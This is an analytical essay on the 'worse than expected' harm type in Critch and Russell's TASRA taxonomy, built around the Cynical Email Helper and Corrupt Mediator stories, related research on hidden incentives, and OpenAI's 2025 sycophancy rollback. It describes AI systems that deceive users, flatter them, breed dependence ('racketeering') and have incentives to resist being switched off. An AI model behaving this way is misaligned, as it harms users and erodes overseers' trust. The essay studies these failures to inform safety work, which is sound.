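# "Worse than expected" AI harms in Critch and Russell's TASRA: the Cynical Email Helper and the Corrupt Mediator

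## What makes a harm "worse than expected" rather than one of the other five types?

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, sort the harms artificial intelligence could do to whole societies into six types. The name is short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". The types are based on accountability, meaning who created the technology and what they expected of it. Type 3, "worse than expected", covers AI that its creators meant to have a large and usually good effect, but that does damage they did not foresee. The paper illustrates this type with two invented stories, the Cynical Email Helper, in which a writing assistant makes its users distrust each other, and the Corrupt Mediator, in which a negotiation tool makes governments dependent on it.

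Critch and Russell use "societal-scale harm" to mean harm to a society or its institutions, such as a financial system, or harm to individuals that is widespread enough. *TASRA* appeared a few weeks after leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In his post announcing the paper, Critch presented it partly as a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. Most technical papers on large-scale risk had focused on a single advanced system with the wrong goals. Critch and Russell wanted a list that also covered harms from many systems interacting and from people misusing systems that work as designed.

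Both Type 3 stories depend on how machine learning works. A learning system produces outputs, receives a score for them (the feedback signal), and adjusts to produce more of the kinds that scored well. Developers can seldom measure directly whether a product benefits people, so they usually score a proxy they can count, such as how often users accept a suggestion. Training then pushes the proxy up whether or not people benefit.

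### The decision tree

Critch and Russell borrowed their method, the fault tree, from safety engineering. A fault tree starts from an event that engineers want to avoid and branches at questions about what could cause it, such as whether a given part worked or how hot the room was. If the answers at every branch cover all the possibilities, the tree's end points, called leaves, cover every way the event can happen. Critch and Russell point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive, but useless. They chose to sort by accountability because it is relevant to where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

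Critch and Russell's decision tree starts from a societal-scale harm brought about by an AI technology. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If so, the next question is "Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society?" If they don't, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected", which includes lab leaks and surprisingly addictive open-source products. If they do, the next question is "Do the creators expect it to pose a substantial risk to society?" If they don't, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected". The paper's one-line example is "a popular product that creates problems and partially solves them only for its users".

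If the creators did expect a substantial risk, the type depends on whether they meant to harm anyone. Unintended harm is Type 4, "willful indifference", in which people pursuing profit or influence allow misinformation, pollution or mental illness as a side effect. Intended harm is Type 5, "criminal weaponization", or Type 6, "state weaponization", if the creators act on behalf of a government.

The test for Type 3 does not strictly require good intentions. Critch and Russell write of "well-intentioned interventions that go wrong", but a company that expected to change society and cared only about revenue would also qualify, as long as it saw no substantial risk. A Type 2 harm is usually an unpleasant surprise to its makers too, and in ordinary English could be called worse than expected. It doesn't count as Type 3 because the question about impact comes before the question about risk and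 already rules it out.

### An earlier tree, for extinction only

Three years before TASRA, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presented a tree that divides cases at nearly the same points. ARCHES considers only events that would end in human extinction. Its central term is "prepotent" AI, meaning technology whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of humans could stop or reverse. Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI misaligned if humans could not survive the result.

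| What the makers knew or did | ARCHES (2020) | TASRA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| No single group was responsible | Uncoordinated development | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| They missed how powerful the technology would be | Unrecognized prepotence | Type 2, bigger than expected |
| They saw its power and missed the danger | Unrecognized misalignment | Type 3, worse than expected |
| They saw the danger and never agreed to deployment | Involuntary deployment | No leaf of its own |
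| They saw the danger and deployed it anyway | Voluntary deployment, from indifference, malice or confusion | Types 4, 5 and 6 |

ARCHES sets a much higher threshold for harm than TASRA. Its tree is about extinction, so it would exclude an email assistant that makes a billion people warier of each other, which is TASRA's leading example of a "worse than expected" harm. One argument from ARCHES still applies to TASRA. Critch and Krueger reason that a team that underestimates a system's power has based its safety work on false assumptions, so it has probably misjudged the system's safety too. If they are right, "bigger than expected" and "worse than expected" will often both describe the same product, and its label will depend only on which question is asked first.

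Critch's later paper with Tsimerman, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), classifies scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. It sorts them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who, rather than by what the makers expected. Outcomes the makers failed to foresee all fall into one class, unintentional.

### Cases at the borders

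In practice, Type 2 and Type 3 harms usually differ in the size of the audience. In the story of the Indulging Advice Bot, a team builds a chatbot for people who want to talk about stress. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret talking to the bot. The team then deliberately releases an open-source version online, and it spreads until more than half of all people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. The bot often advises users to get some distance from sources of stress. This advice had little effect in the trial, which did not recruit groups of friends. Once whole circles of friends hear it, quitting a job or a degree starts to look normal, and many of them quit together, so education suffers and unemployment rises.

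Critch and Russell classify the bot's harm as Type 2 because its team didn't foresee how, or how widely, people would adopt it. If a company had released the same bot expecting half of all young adults to use it, identical damage would be Type 3. The Email Helper's maker is that kind of company, a technology giant with over a billion users. The distinction shows what each developer got wrong. The bot's team should have asked what would happen if the product spread. The Email Helper's makers had every reason to expect it to spread, but misjudged what it would do to its users.

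Type 4 differs from Type 3 in what the makers know, and that can change while the product stays the same. Critch and Russell illustrate Type 4 with a story called Harmful A/B Testing. A firm called X-corp tries to gain users through automated A/B testing, which shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps whichever does better. The system learns that the user base grows faster when users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that the company has no adequate way to check whether its users benefit, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of these employees gets an outside non-profit to audit the firm, but the testing system is too opaque to yield conclusive evidence, no regulation requires it to be intelligible, and X-corp carries on.

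Up to the first complaint, this could be a Type 3 story. Oddly, no one at X-corp ever has proof of harm, because the employees object to missing checks and the audit ends without a finding of fault. If the case still belongs in Type 4, as Critch and Russell intend, then "expecting" a substantial risk has to include hearing a credible warning and declining to look into it. That standard is reasonable and close to what lawyers mean by recklessness, but the question in the tree does not state it.

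Type 1 is hard to apply when it is unclear what counts as one technology with one maker. The "flash crash" of 2010 clearly had no single maker, because trading algorithms from many companies interacted to wipe more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The Corrupt Mediator clearly does have one, since a single company made it, even though many governments use it. But suppose five rival firms each release an email helper and frank writing dies out across the whole population. Each firm is a unified creator that foresaw no substantial risk, which points to Type 3, yet no firm alone caused the change. Critch and Russell's own placements are loose here. In their Type 1 story Self-Fulfilling Pessimism, scientists develop an algorithm for predicting facts about people, including whether they are likely to be arrested. Employers and police then adopt it and trap innocent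 people in unemployment. Those scientists look like identifiable creators. The story fits Type 1 only because the short description of that leaf covers accountability for a technology's "creation or use", while the question above it covers only creation.

Harm caused by users raises a different difficulty. In a footnote to *TASRA*, Critch and Russell discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had goaded it into posting racist abuse. Because Microsoft released Tay deliberately and meant it to interact with all of society, they suggest that it "might be better viewed" as Type 3, "or perhaps Type 5". They add that one may view the safety problems of Bing Chat, Microsoft's later chatbot, in a similar way. They do not explain why Type 5, criminal weaponization, is a candidate, but presumably it is because the people who baited Tay wanted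 the abuse. The tree's test, however, is whether the *creators* intended harm, and Microsoft did not. Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 also includes people who repurpose someone else's harmless system, for instance by making software for delivery drones carry explosives. Read loosely, that could cover the users who baited Tay. Critch and Russell's hesitation seems fair, because a classification built around creators has no natural place for harm that users set out to cause.

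### Whose expectation, when, and of how much?

These cases all depend on what it means for a company to "expect" a harm, since people within it may disagree. In the X-corp story, the staff expect trouble while the management prefers not to. Critch and Krueger noticed this problem in 2020. They treat an institution as one party only if it is organised and united enough to model as one person, but leave open when that holds. They suggest that developers too poorly coordinated to have a clear consensus may fit "uncoordinated development" better. Applied to TASRA, that rule would move a company with a serious internal dispute out of Type 3 or Type 4 and into Type 1, where nobody is accountable. This would wrongly excuse a company for ignoring its own engineers. It makes more sense to consider what the people with authority to release or withdraw the product expected, together with what others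 had told them, though Critch and Russell do not propose this.

The type of a harm also depends on when it is judged. ARCHES sets a date, because its test is what the team failed to recognize before the technology was both deployed and misaligned. Critch and Russell's questions are in the present tense and give no date. In the Email Helper story, it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern. Judged at launch, the harm is Type 3. If the company kept the feature running after the pattern had become obvious, the harm would be Type 4 from then on, even with the same software and the same victims. It is fine for a case to change type over time, but two people classifying the same product may disagree unless they first agree on a date.

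The paper does not define "substantial". A one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the mental health of a billion people might be negligible judged by its probability but substantial judged by the expected number of victims. The wording also doesn't specify which risk the creators must have had in mind. Suppose a company expects its assistant to put many clerks out of work, which is a substantial risk to society, and the assistant instead makes its users paranoid. Read literally, the question is answered yes and the case is classified as Type 4, even though nobody foresaw the paranoia. Type 3 can cover such cases only if the question is about the kind of harm that actually occurred.

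The tree places even a developer that publicly warns of catastrophe and works hard to prevent it under "willful indifference", alongside X-corp, because the developer is a unified group that expects a major impact, has announced that it expects a substantial risk, and intends no harm. The example is realistic. Executives of AI companies signed the extinction statement that Critch and Russell quote in their opening paragraph, and Critch and Tsimerman count developers among the hundreds of people who have given such warnings.

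One reply is that the questions concern a particular technology, so each system needs its own answers. A laboratory may believe that some future model could be catastrophic and still sincerely believe that its email assistant is harmless. If the assistant then damages trust among its users, the harm is Type 3, even if the laboratory's chief executive has signed warnings about AI. This reply seems right and covers most everyday products, but it doesn't cover a developer whose warnings concern the very model it is releasing. For that developer, one could count only the risk it believes will remain after its precautions. But then developers could avoid Type 4 by being confident in their own safeguards, and overconfident companies would do so most often. It is simpler to conclude that Type 4 is broader than its label, "willful indifference", suggests. It includes everyone who foresaw a substantial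 risk and meant no harm, whether or not they were careful. ARCHES, by contrast, had a separate category for developers who knew the danger and never agreed to deployment.

### Coding intent on its own

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) codes each risk on three separate fields instead of sending it down a single path. The fields are the entity that causes the risk (human, AI or other), the intent, and the timing relative to deployment, and anyone unsure about one can still fill in the other two. A risk is "intentional" if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if it is an unexpected one. By that definition a side effect that a company foresees and tolerates is intentional, so Type 4 would sit with the weapons of Types 5 and 6, and Types 2 and 3 would both be unintentional. The scheme does not separate "bigger than expected" from "worse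 than expected", since no field records how much impact the makers foresaw. Of the 1,725 risks collected from 74 published frameworks, 35% were coded as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and 62% as arising after deployment. These figures describe what writers on AI risk have listed, not how often anything happens, and Slattery and colleagues note that the repository does not capture likelihood or severity.

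The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms from deployed AI. In July 2026 it showed 560 incidents coded as unintentional under the same scheme, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. These 988 incidents are only part of the collection, whose incident numbers had passed 1,600 by then. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers the full database, 51% of incidents are classified as intentional. Much of this deliberate harm is fraud. Of the 426 incidents that the tracker attributes to malicious actors, 329 are scams or targeted manipulation.

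Language models do this sorting, and the human judgments used to check them are not very reliable. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently read ten incidents. Their agreement on how severe the harm was scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Picking out the societal-scale cases would require judging severity.

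Most of the incidents are plainly not on that scale. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 additions from May to July 2026. They include 27 cases of scams and impersonation, 19 of errors in court filings and other formal records, and 18 involving robotaxis, robots and other physical systems, among them a driverless car that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. Atherton also warns against reading the clusters as frequencies, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. So the counts cannot show how common Type 3 harms are. They may also miss the typical case altogether, because an incident report needs an event with a date and usually a victim, and there is no such event when a billion people grow slightly more guarded in their email over several years.

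## How does a well-meant system come to do harm in the two stories?

### The Cynical Email Helper

In the Cynical Email Helper story, a technology giant releases a feature that reads a user's email and drafts whole replies, sometimes several paragraphs long. Many users can't tell why the helper suggests what it does, so the company adds a short private explanation of why each message might be a good idea, and these explanations lead to the harm.

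In Critch and Russell's example, Julia invites the user to a party at eight. The helper drafts a reply that accepts and asks whether nine would be all right. It explains the draft by reminding the user of plans with Kevin until 8:30, and adds that there is no need to mention those plans to Julia because "she might be jealous or offended". The reply and the reminder are harmless, but the helper has no basis for its guess about Julia's feelings, and Julia can't correct the guess because she never sees it.

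The company programs the helper to learn only from whether the user sends the suggested message. Users send more of these messages when the accompanying explanation makes them nervous, for instance by pointing out how the other person could get angry. They feel that the helper is supporting them through a tricky situation. Training therefore gradually shifts the explanations towards secrecy and fear of giving offence, though nobody at the company designed this. Eventually a large part of the population is anxious about writing to other people and easier to offend, since frank messages have become rare.

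Everyone takes years to notice the change, partly because it is gradual and partly because each user feels helped. The company's figures look good throughout. Its staff later wish they had asked users a question like "how are you feeling about your email today?", which would have measured the product's effect on people separately from how much they used it.

People can use a system more while benefiting from it less, as an invented example shows. Suppose users accept 60 of every 100 suggestions when the explanations are plain and 66 when they are anxious. Each accepted message gives the user 1 unit of benefit, and each anxious explanation causes worry that takes away 0.3 units, whether or not the message is sent. For every 100 suggestions, the anxious explanations raise the number accepted from 60 to 66 but reduce the net benefit from 60 units to 36.

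| Invented example, per 100 suggestions | Plain explanations | Anxious explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages accepted | 60 | 66 |
| Cost of worry | 0 | 30 |
| Net benefit | 60 | 36 |
| Net benefit per message | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Acceptance rises by 10% while the benefit falls by 40%. The figure of 0.3 is arbitrary, but any figure above 0.06 would leave users worse off, because the extra acceptances are worth only 0.06. The helper can also shift gradually from one style to the other. If a share *p* of the explanations are anxious, acceptance is 0.60 + 0.06*p* and net benefit is 0.60 − 0.24*p*. Each increase in *p* raises acceptance and lowers net benefit, so a company that watches only acceptance gets no warning of the harm.

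Julia also loses something when her friend starts to write guardedly, and the numbers don't include that loss. Effects on people like her also make the missing measurement harder. A company would normally check for harm by withholding the feature from some users and comparing their answers with everyone else's. But those users would still get email from people who have the helper, so they would grow more guarded too, and the comparison would understate the damage.

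Critch and Russell assume without argument that nervous users send more of the suggested messages. A nervous user might just as easily delete the draft and write something else, or not reply at all. But the story still works if only a few kinds of explanations that make users nervous raise acceptance, because training will tend to reinforce those kinds.

### The Corrupt Mediator

A new company called Mediation.AI sells language tools to large institutions that cannot keep up with their correspondence during negotiations. Governments of neighbouring states and jurisdictions begin using the tools to negotiate laws and treaties. The company wants the tools to mediate well and uses engagement as a proxy for that, so the tools learn strategies that increase engagement.

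The mediation software becomes good at settling short-term disputes, and each settlement relieves the staff handling it. Meanwhile, the agreements between their governments grow increasingly complex, until the governments depend on the software to handle foreign affairs. International trade goes into a long decline that no single country can reverse through negotiation, and wars gradually become more frequent.

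Critch and Russell don't explain why nobody steps in during the mediator story, and they don't name a missing question, though they do for the email helper. Presumably the staff see one solved problem after another. Useful measurements would cover the agreements rather than the sessions, such as how often a settled matter comes back or whether officials could still administer a treaty with the software switched off.

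A second invented example shows why engagement is a bad proxy for good mediation. Suppose each settled dispute leads to *r* new ones on average, say through an exception that somebody later has to interpret. Then *D* initial disputes lead to *Dr* more, then *Dr*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total number of uses is *D*/(1 − *r*). Ten disputes lead to 20 uses if *r* is 0.5 and 100 uses if *r* is 0.9, though the staff may be equally pleased with every settlement in both cases. A company that keeps the most-used version will keep the one whose agreements cause the most new disputes.

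The pull also gets stronger as the agreements get worse. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.1 adds about one use, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds fifty. But the formula counts every use, however late. If follow-up disputes take a year to surface and the company compares versions after three months, both versions score 10 and there is no pull.

### Deception, racketeering and self-preservation

Critch and Russell name three problems that can arise even when a system serves only one user. "Deception" is a risk when user feedback alone defines the system's objective, since the system may do well partly by tricking users into thinking it is more helpful than it is. "Racketeering" is a risk when the objective increases with engagement. The system may then make users rely on it more by creating new problems for them, for instance by debilitating them or raising what others expect of them. The word describes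 only behaviour that training rewards, and does not imply that the system understands the purpose of the scheme as a human racketeer would. "Self-preservation" is the incentive to stop the user from turning the system off, which the system might do through deception or racketeering.

The Email Helper deceives its users by making an ordinary invitation look delicate and then taking credit for handling it. It also racketeers in both of the ways the definition gives as examples, by making its users anxious and making the people they write to easier to offend. However, the racketeering may be a by-product. The system is rewarded for a worrying explanation as soon as the user presses send, and that reward doesn't depend on whether the user needs more help next month.

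In the Corrupt Mediator, the extra engagement comes from new disputes, so this is racketeering in the full sense. The story involves much less deception than the Cynical Email Helper, because the disputes are real and the tool does settle them, though the staff overrate its value to their governments.

Nobody in either story tries to switch the system off, so neither system acts to preserve itself. Dependence protects the mediator anyway, since a government that can't run its foreign affairs without the software can hardly stop using it.

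### Why the mediator is the harder case

Critch and Krueger classify delegation to AI by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one stakeholder relies on one system. In multi/single delegation, several stakeholders rely on one system, and in multi/multi delegation, several stakeholders rely on several systems. Critch and Russell use the same terms and treat the three problems above as single/single problems. They argue that protecting society requires a larger model: a game with at least four players, namely the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society.

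The Email Helper looks like single/single delegation repeated a billion times, with the people who receive the emails as the neglected fourth player. The mediator serves several governments at once, so it is multi/single from the start. It is also doubtful whether each government counts as one stakeholder, because the official who gives all the feedback is relieved when a dispute ends, while the government has to live with the extra clause for decades. Asking users how they feel would catch at least part of the email helper's harm, but the mediator's users would sincerely give favourable answers that would not reveal the harm.

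A government that wants a simpler treaty needs the consent of the other signatories. Exporters and countries outside the treaty also bear some of the damage, though they never use the tool.

Even with better feedback and no interest in engagement, a mediator can face a conflict between proposing a deal that looks good to both parties and proposing one that treats them equitably over time. Elsewhere in their paper, Critch and Russell describe a mediator that closes a deal by proposing a plan that is great for one side and potentially terrible for the other, in a way the losing side can't recognise in advance. If the mediator avoids such plans, that side may see nothing it likes and walk away. The conflict disappears only if the parties come to hold the same beliefs. Critch and Russell still propose research on AI mediation, which they call a long shot that might reduce the incentives for war.

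### Would the mediator learn to breed disputes?

A complicated treaty leads people to use the mediator more only later, when the next dispute arises. If Mediation.AI rewards the tool only for results in the current session, such as whether the staff accept the settlement, one would expect the tool to ignore later benefits. Researchers call such a system myopic.

David Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, helped to test that expectation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), written with Maharaj and Leike. They studied algorithms that change the data they will later receive, as a news recommender does when it changes what its readers like. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. A present incentive is "hidden" if the system behaves as though it were not there, and "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour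 given enough capacity and training. A system "pursues" the incentive if it carries out the behaviour.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But an agent that learns only from its present reward should defect every time, because defecting always gives it 0.5 more now. Cooperation in this test represents an investment in future reward, which the designers don't want, even though the word sounds benign. For the mediator, such an investment would be a clause that brings in more disputes.

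Simple learning algorithms almost always passed the test by defecting. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still updated itself on present reward alone, yet large populations often ended up cooperating, because learners that happened to cooperate scored better and the outer loop copied them. Failures also occurred without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the reward that earlier cooperation had earned.

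Mediation.AI would have an outer loop if it released several versions of the tool and kept the most popular, as X-corp does in Harmful A/B Testing. Rewarding only the current session would then be poor protection. It is less clear that the loop would get enough feedback to have much effect. Krueger and colleagues saw more failures with larger populations and more frequent selection, but there are only about two hundred national governments, and a treaty may take years to go wrong. The Email Helper's maker, with a billion users, gets its results almost at once. However, the mediator's customers also include smaller jurisdictions, and staff-level disputes could be frequent and short.

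In a toy news recommender, Krueger and colleagues assumed that showing people a story makes them more interested in its topic. Selecting recommenders for how well they predicted clicks made readers' interests drift faster and further, but only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection led to less drift than ordinary training did, so a trial with a weak system could be falsely reassuring. The researchers also tried moving each learner between copies of its environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely fixed the problem in simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

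More recent work with language models suggests the same. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found in *MONA* that ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits early steps with later rewards, taught models tricks that took several steps to earn a reward, while training on the same feedback one step at a time did not. But the tricks came back when the score for a step depended on what happened afterwards. A mediator scored on whether staff return next month would be in that position. One-step training also does nothing about tricks that earn a reward immediately, such as the Email Helper's anxious explanations.

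The company may look beyond the current session. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, report that recommenders were traditionally myopic but that developers increasingly train them for long-term engagement. Their simulation also suggests that the harm may not require a long-run strategy. A recommender with a long horizon drove its simulated users' preferences towards one spot, and a myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. Standard engagement metrics don't measure whether such shifts are good or bad.

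The most believable account of how the mediator could do harm is simpler, and it doesn't require the tool to learn anything about next year. If the quickest way to satisfy both sides is to write a special exception for the current dispute, a completely short-sighted tool will write thousands of exceptions and leave a treaty that nobody can manage unaided.

Human mediators seem to have a related problem. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and concluded that mediation helps the parties settle in the short run but can leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached alone. This supports the idea that a welcome settlement can cause trouble later, although the cause is different. The agreements Beardsley studied weaken as the mediator's influence wanes and the parties' demands change, whereas Mediation.AI's software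 remains in constant use. That might even hold the agreements together, but it would also create the dependence that the story describes.

### Would governments notice, or change supplier?

Critch and Russell do not discuss this, and here the mediator's story is weaker than the email helper's, because it is hard to believe that every foreign ministry would miss a long decline. Nobody keeps official statistics on how guarded people are in their emails, but governments count their trade, employ treaty lawyers, and can see that an agreement has grown from forty pages to four thousand. They could also compare themselves with governments that never bought the tool.

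The cause would be hard to work out, since trade falls for many reasons and each settlement looks like a success on its own. Acting on it would be even harder. A government that cancelled its subscription would still be bound by the treaties, and would have to interpret them by hand while its neighbours still had the software. The staff advising on renewal would also have a reason to keep the tool, because it reduces their work.

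A rival supplier could advertise shorter treaties and fewer repeat disputes, which ought to appeal to a finance ministry. But if the rival also trained its tool for engagement, the tool would have the same fault. If neighbouring governments picked different suppliers, the result would be multi/multi delegation, and Critch and Russell warn that separate systems can then end up in a prisoner's dilemma and undo each other's work. So governments would probably notice that something was wrong but might still be slow to get out. The story makes the stronger claim that no country can negotiate its way out at all.

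### From complex treaties to war

Critch and Russell describe the decline in trade in one sentence and the rise in wars in another. The only reason they give for the wars is "diminished incentives to cooperate", and they cite no evidence for either change.

Economists have since found some support for the link between trade and war. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, found that more trade significantly reduces both the probability and the intensity of conflict between countries. Because friendly countries trade more anyway, the team used the spread of air freight, which greatly shortened distances for some pairs of countries and hardly changed them for others. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea and under 3,000 by air. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a think-tank commentary that one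 of the paper's authors co-wrote, doubling the trade between two countries cuts their probability of armed conflict by roughly 30%. If the effect were the same in reverse, halving their trade would raise that probability by about 43%, usually from a low base.

Ito's *Trade and War, Revisited* (2025) also found fewer militarised disputes between pairs of countries with stronger trade ties, although the total number of such disputes has not fallen since the Second World War. But the effect of a decline in trade depends on which trade declines. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's *Make Trade Not War?* (2008) studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while openness to world trade makes it more likely, because it leaves a country less dependent on any one partner. If the mediator's customers traded less with each other and more with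 everyone else, both effects would make war more likely. If they traded less with everyone, the effects would partly cancel out. The paper also found that trade has a surprisingly large effect on conflict between countries that are close together, like those in the story. An older objection, which CSIS accepts in part, is that dependence on trade gives one state a means of coercing another, as Europe's reliance on Russian gas did.

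The claim that complicated agreements would make trade decline has no comparable support. Complexity could put off a small exporter who can't afford a lawyer, but detail can also help trade by settling in advance what customs officers would otherwise argue about. Software that answers questions about a treaty instantly would also make its length matter less. The story depends on agreements being complex in a way that harms trade, and Critch and Russell do not explain why settling disputes would make them so.

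## Have real systems or experiments shown such effects?

The closest real case to the Cynical Email Helper is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update made GPT-4o, the default model at the time, sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

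### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

OpenAI trains its models partly on scores from several sources, which it calls reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

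Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called that decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious, and OpenAI spent Monday and part of Tuesday restoring an earlier version.

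In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. The April version was one of a handful that OpenAI tried on users, and four employees said that people were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing among versions this way resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. But choosing from a handful of versions is weak selection, and OpenAI's teams mainly blamed the training, which had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

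Much of this matches the email story. OpenAI rewarded momentary approval, its figures looked good, and it lacked the measurement that would have revealed the problem. But flattery makes people surer of themselves, whereas the Email Helper makes them nervous about others.

The other obvious difference is that people noticed within days, not years, because the flattery was absurd. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding, and did not replace it as the default until August, when it released the less flattering GPT-5. The milder flattery therefore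 lasted months, compared with a few days for the blatant kind. The Email Helper's drift is subtler than either, which makes it easier to believe that people in the story take years to notice it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have fallen ill anyway. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a figure for similar people who don't use ChatGPT, this estimate doesn't show how much the product contributed.

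### Did OpenAI expect the risk?

OpenAI certainly expected a major impact, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The choice between Type 3 and Type 4 therefore depends on whether the company expected a substantial risk. It had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

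A developer can know that sycophancy is dangerous without expecting a particular update to be sycophantic. If general awareness were enough, almost every developer who reads the research would fall into Type 4, so what the testers told OpenAI matters more. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, which would keep the April update in Type 3. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI heard a credible warning and launched anyway, which puts the update close to X-corp's conduct in Harmful A/B Testing.

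Harm from the months after the rollback is easier to classify. By 2 May OpenAI had publicly linked this kind of behaviour to mental health and emotional over-reliance, and Altman had said that more than one update was at fault. Harm the March version caused from then on fits Type 4 as the tree defines it, but "willful indifference" is an unfair description because OpenAI was working on a fix.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. But OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of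 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### When people use what they don't value

Social media provides better measurements of the gap between use and benefit. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One held the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm chose by predicting engagement, and the other held the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. The users rated all the posts in random order.

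The algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary), and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with this feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see posts like these, users rated the algorithm's political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the plain feed. Across all posts, they rated its choices slightly higher, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore a bad proxy for what users wanted in political posts but a tolerable one overall, and a company that surveyed its users only about the whole feed would have found nothing wrong.

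These are reactions to single posts and may not last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

A newer audit suggests why engagement can be a poor measure of what people value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. The accounts people followed tended to post in line with the values they said they held (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted tended to go against those values (−0.15). People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well, presumably because people often reply to posts they object to, and X's algorithm has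 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and in a repeat of the study the mismatch disappeared for Republicans. If it is right, it also applies to the Corrupt Mediator, because an official who comes back because the last treaty broke down counts as engaged, much like a user who replies to a post they detest.

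### Advice that people prefer and are worse for

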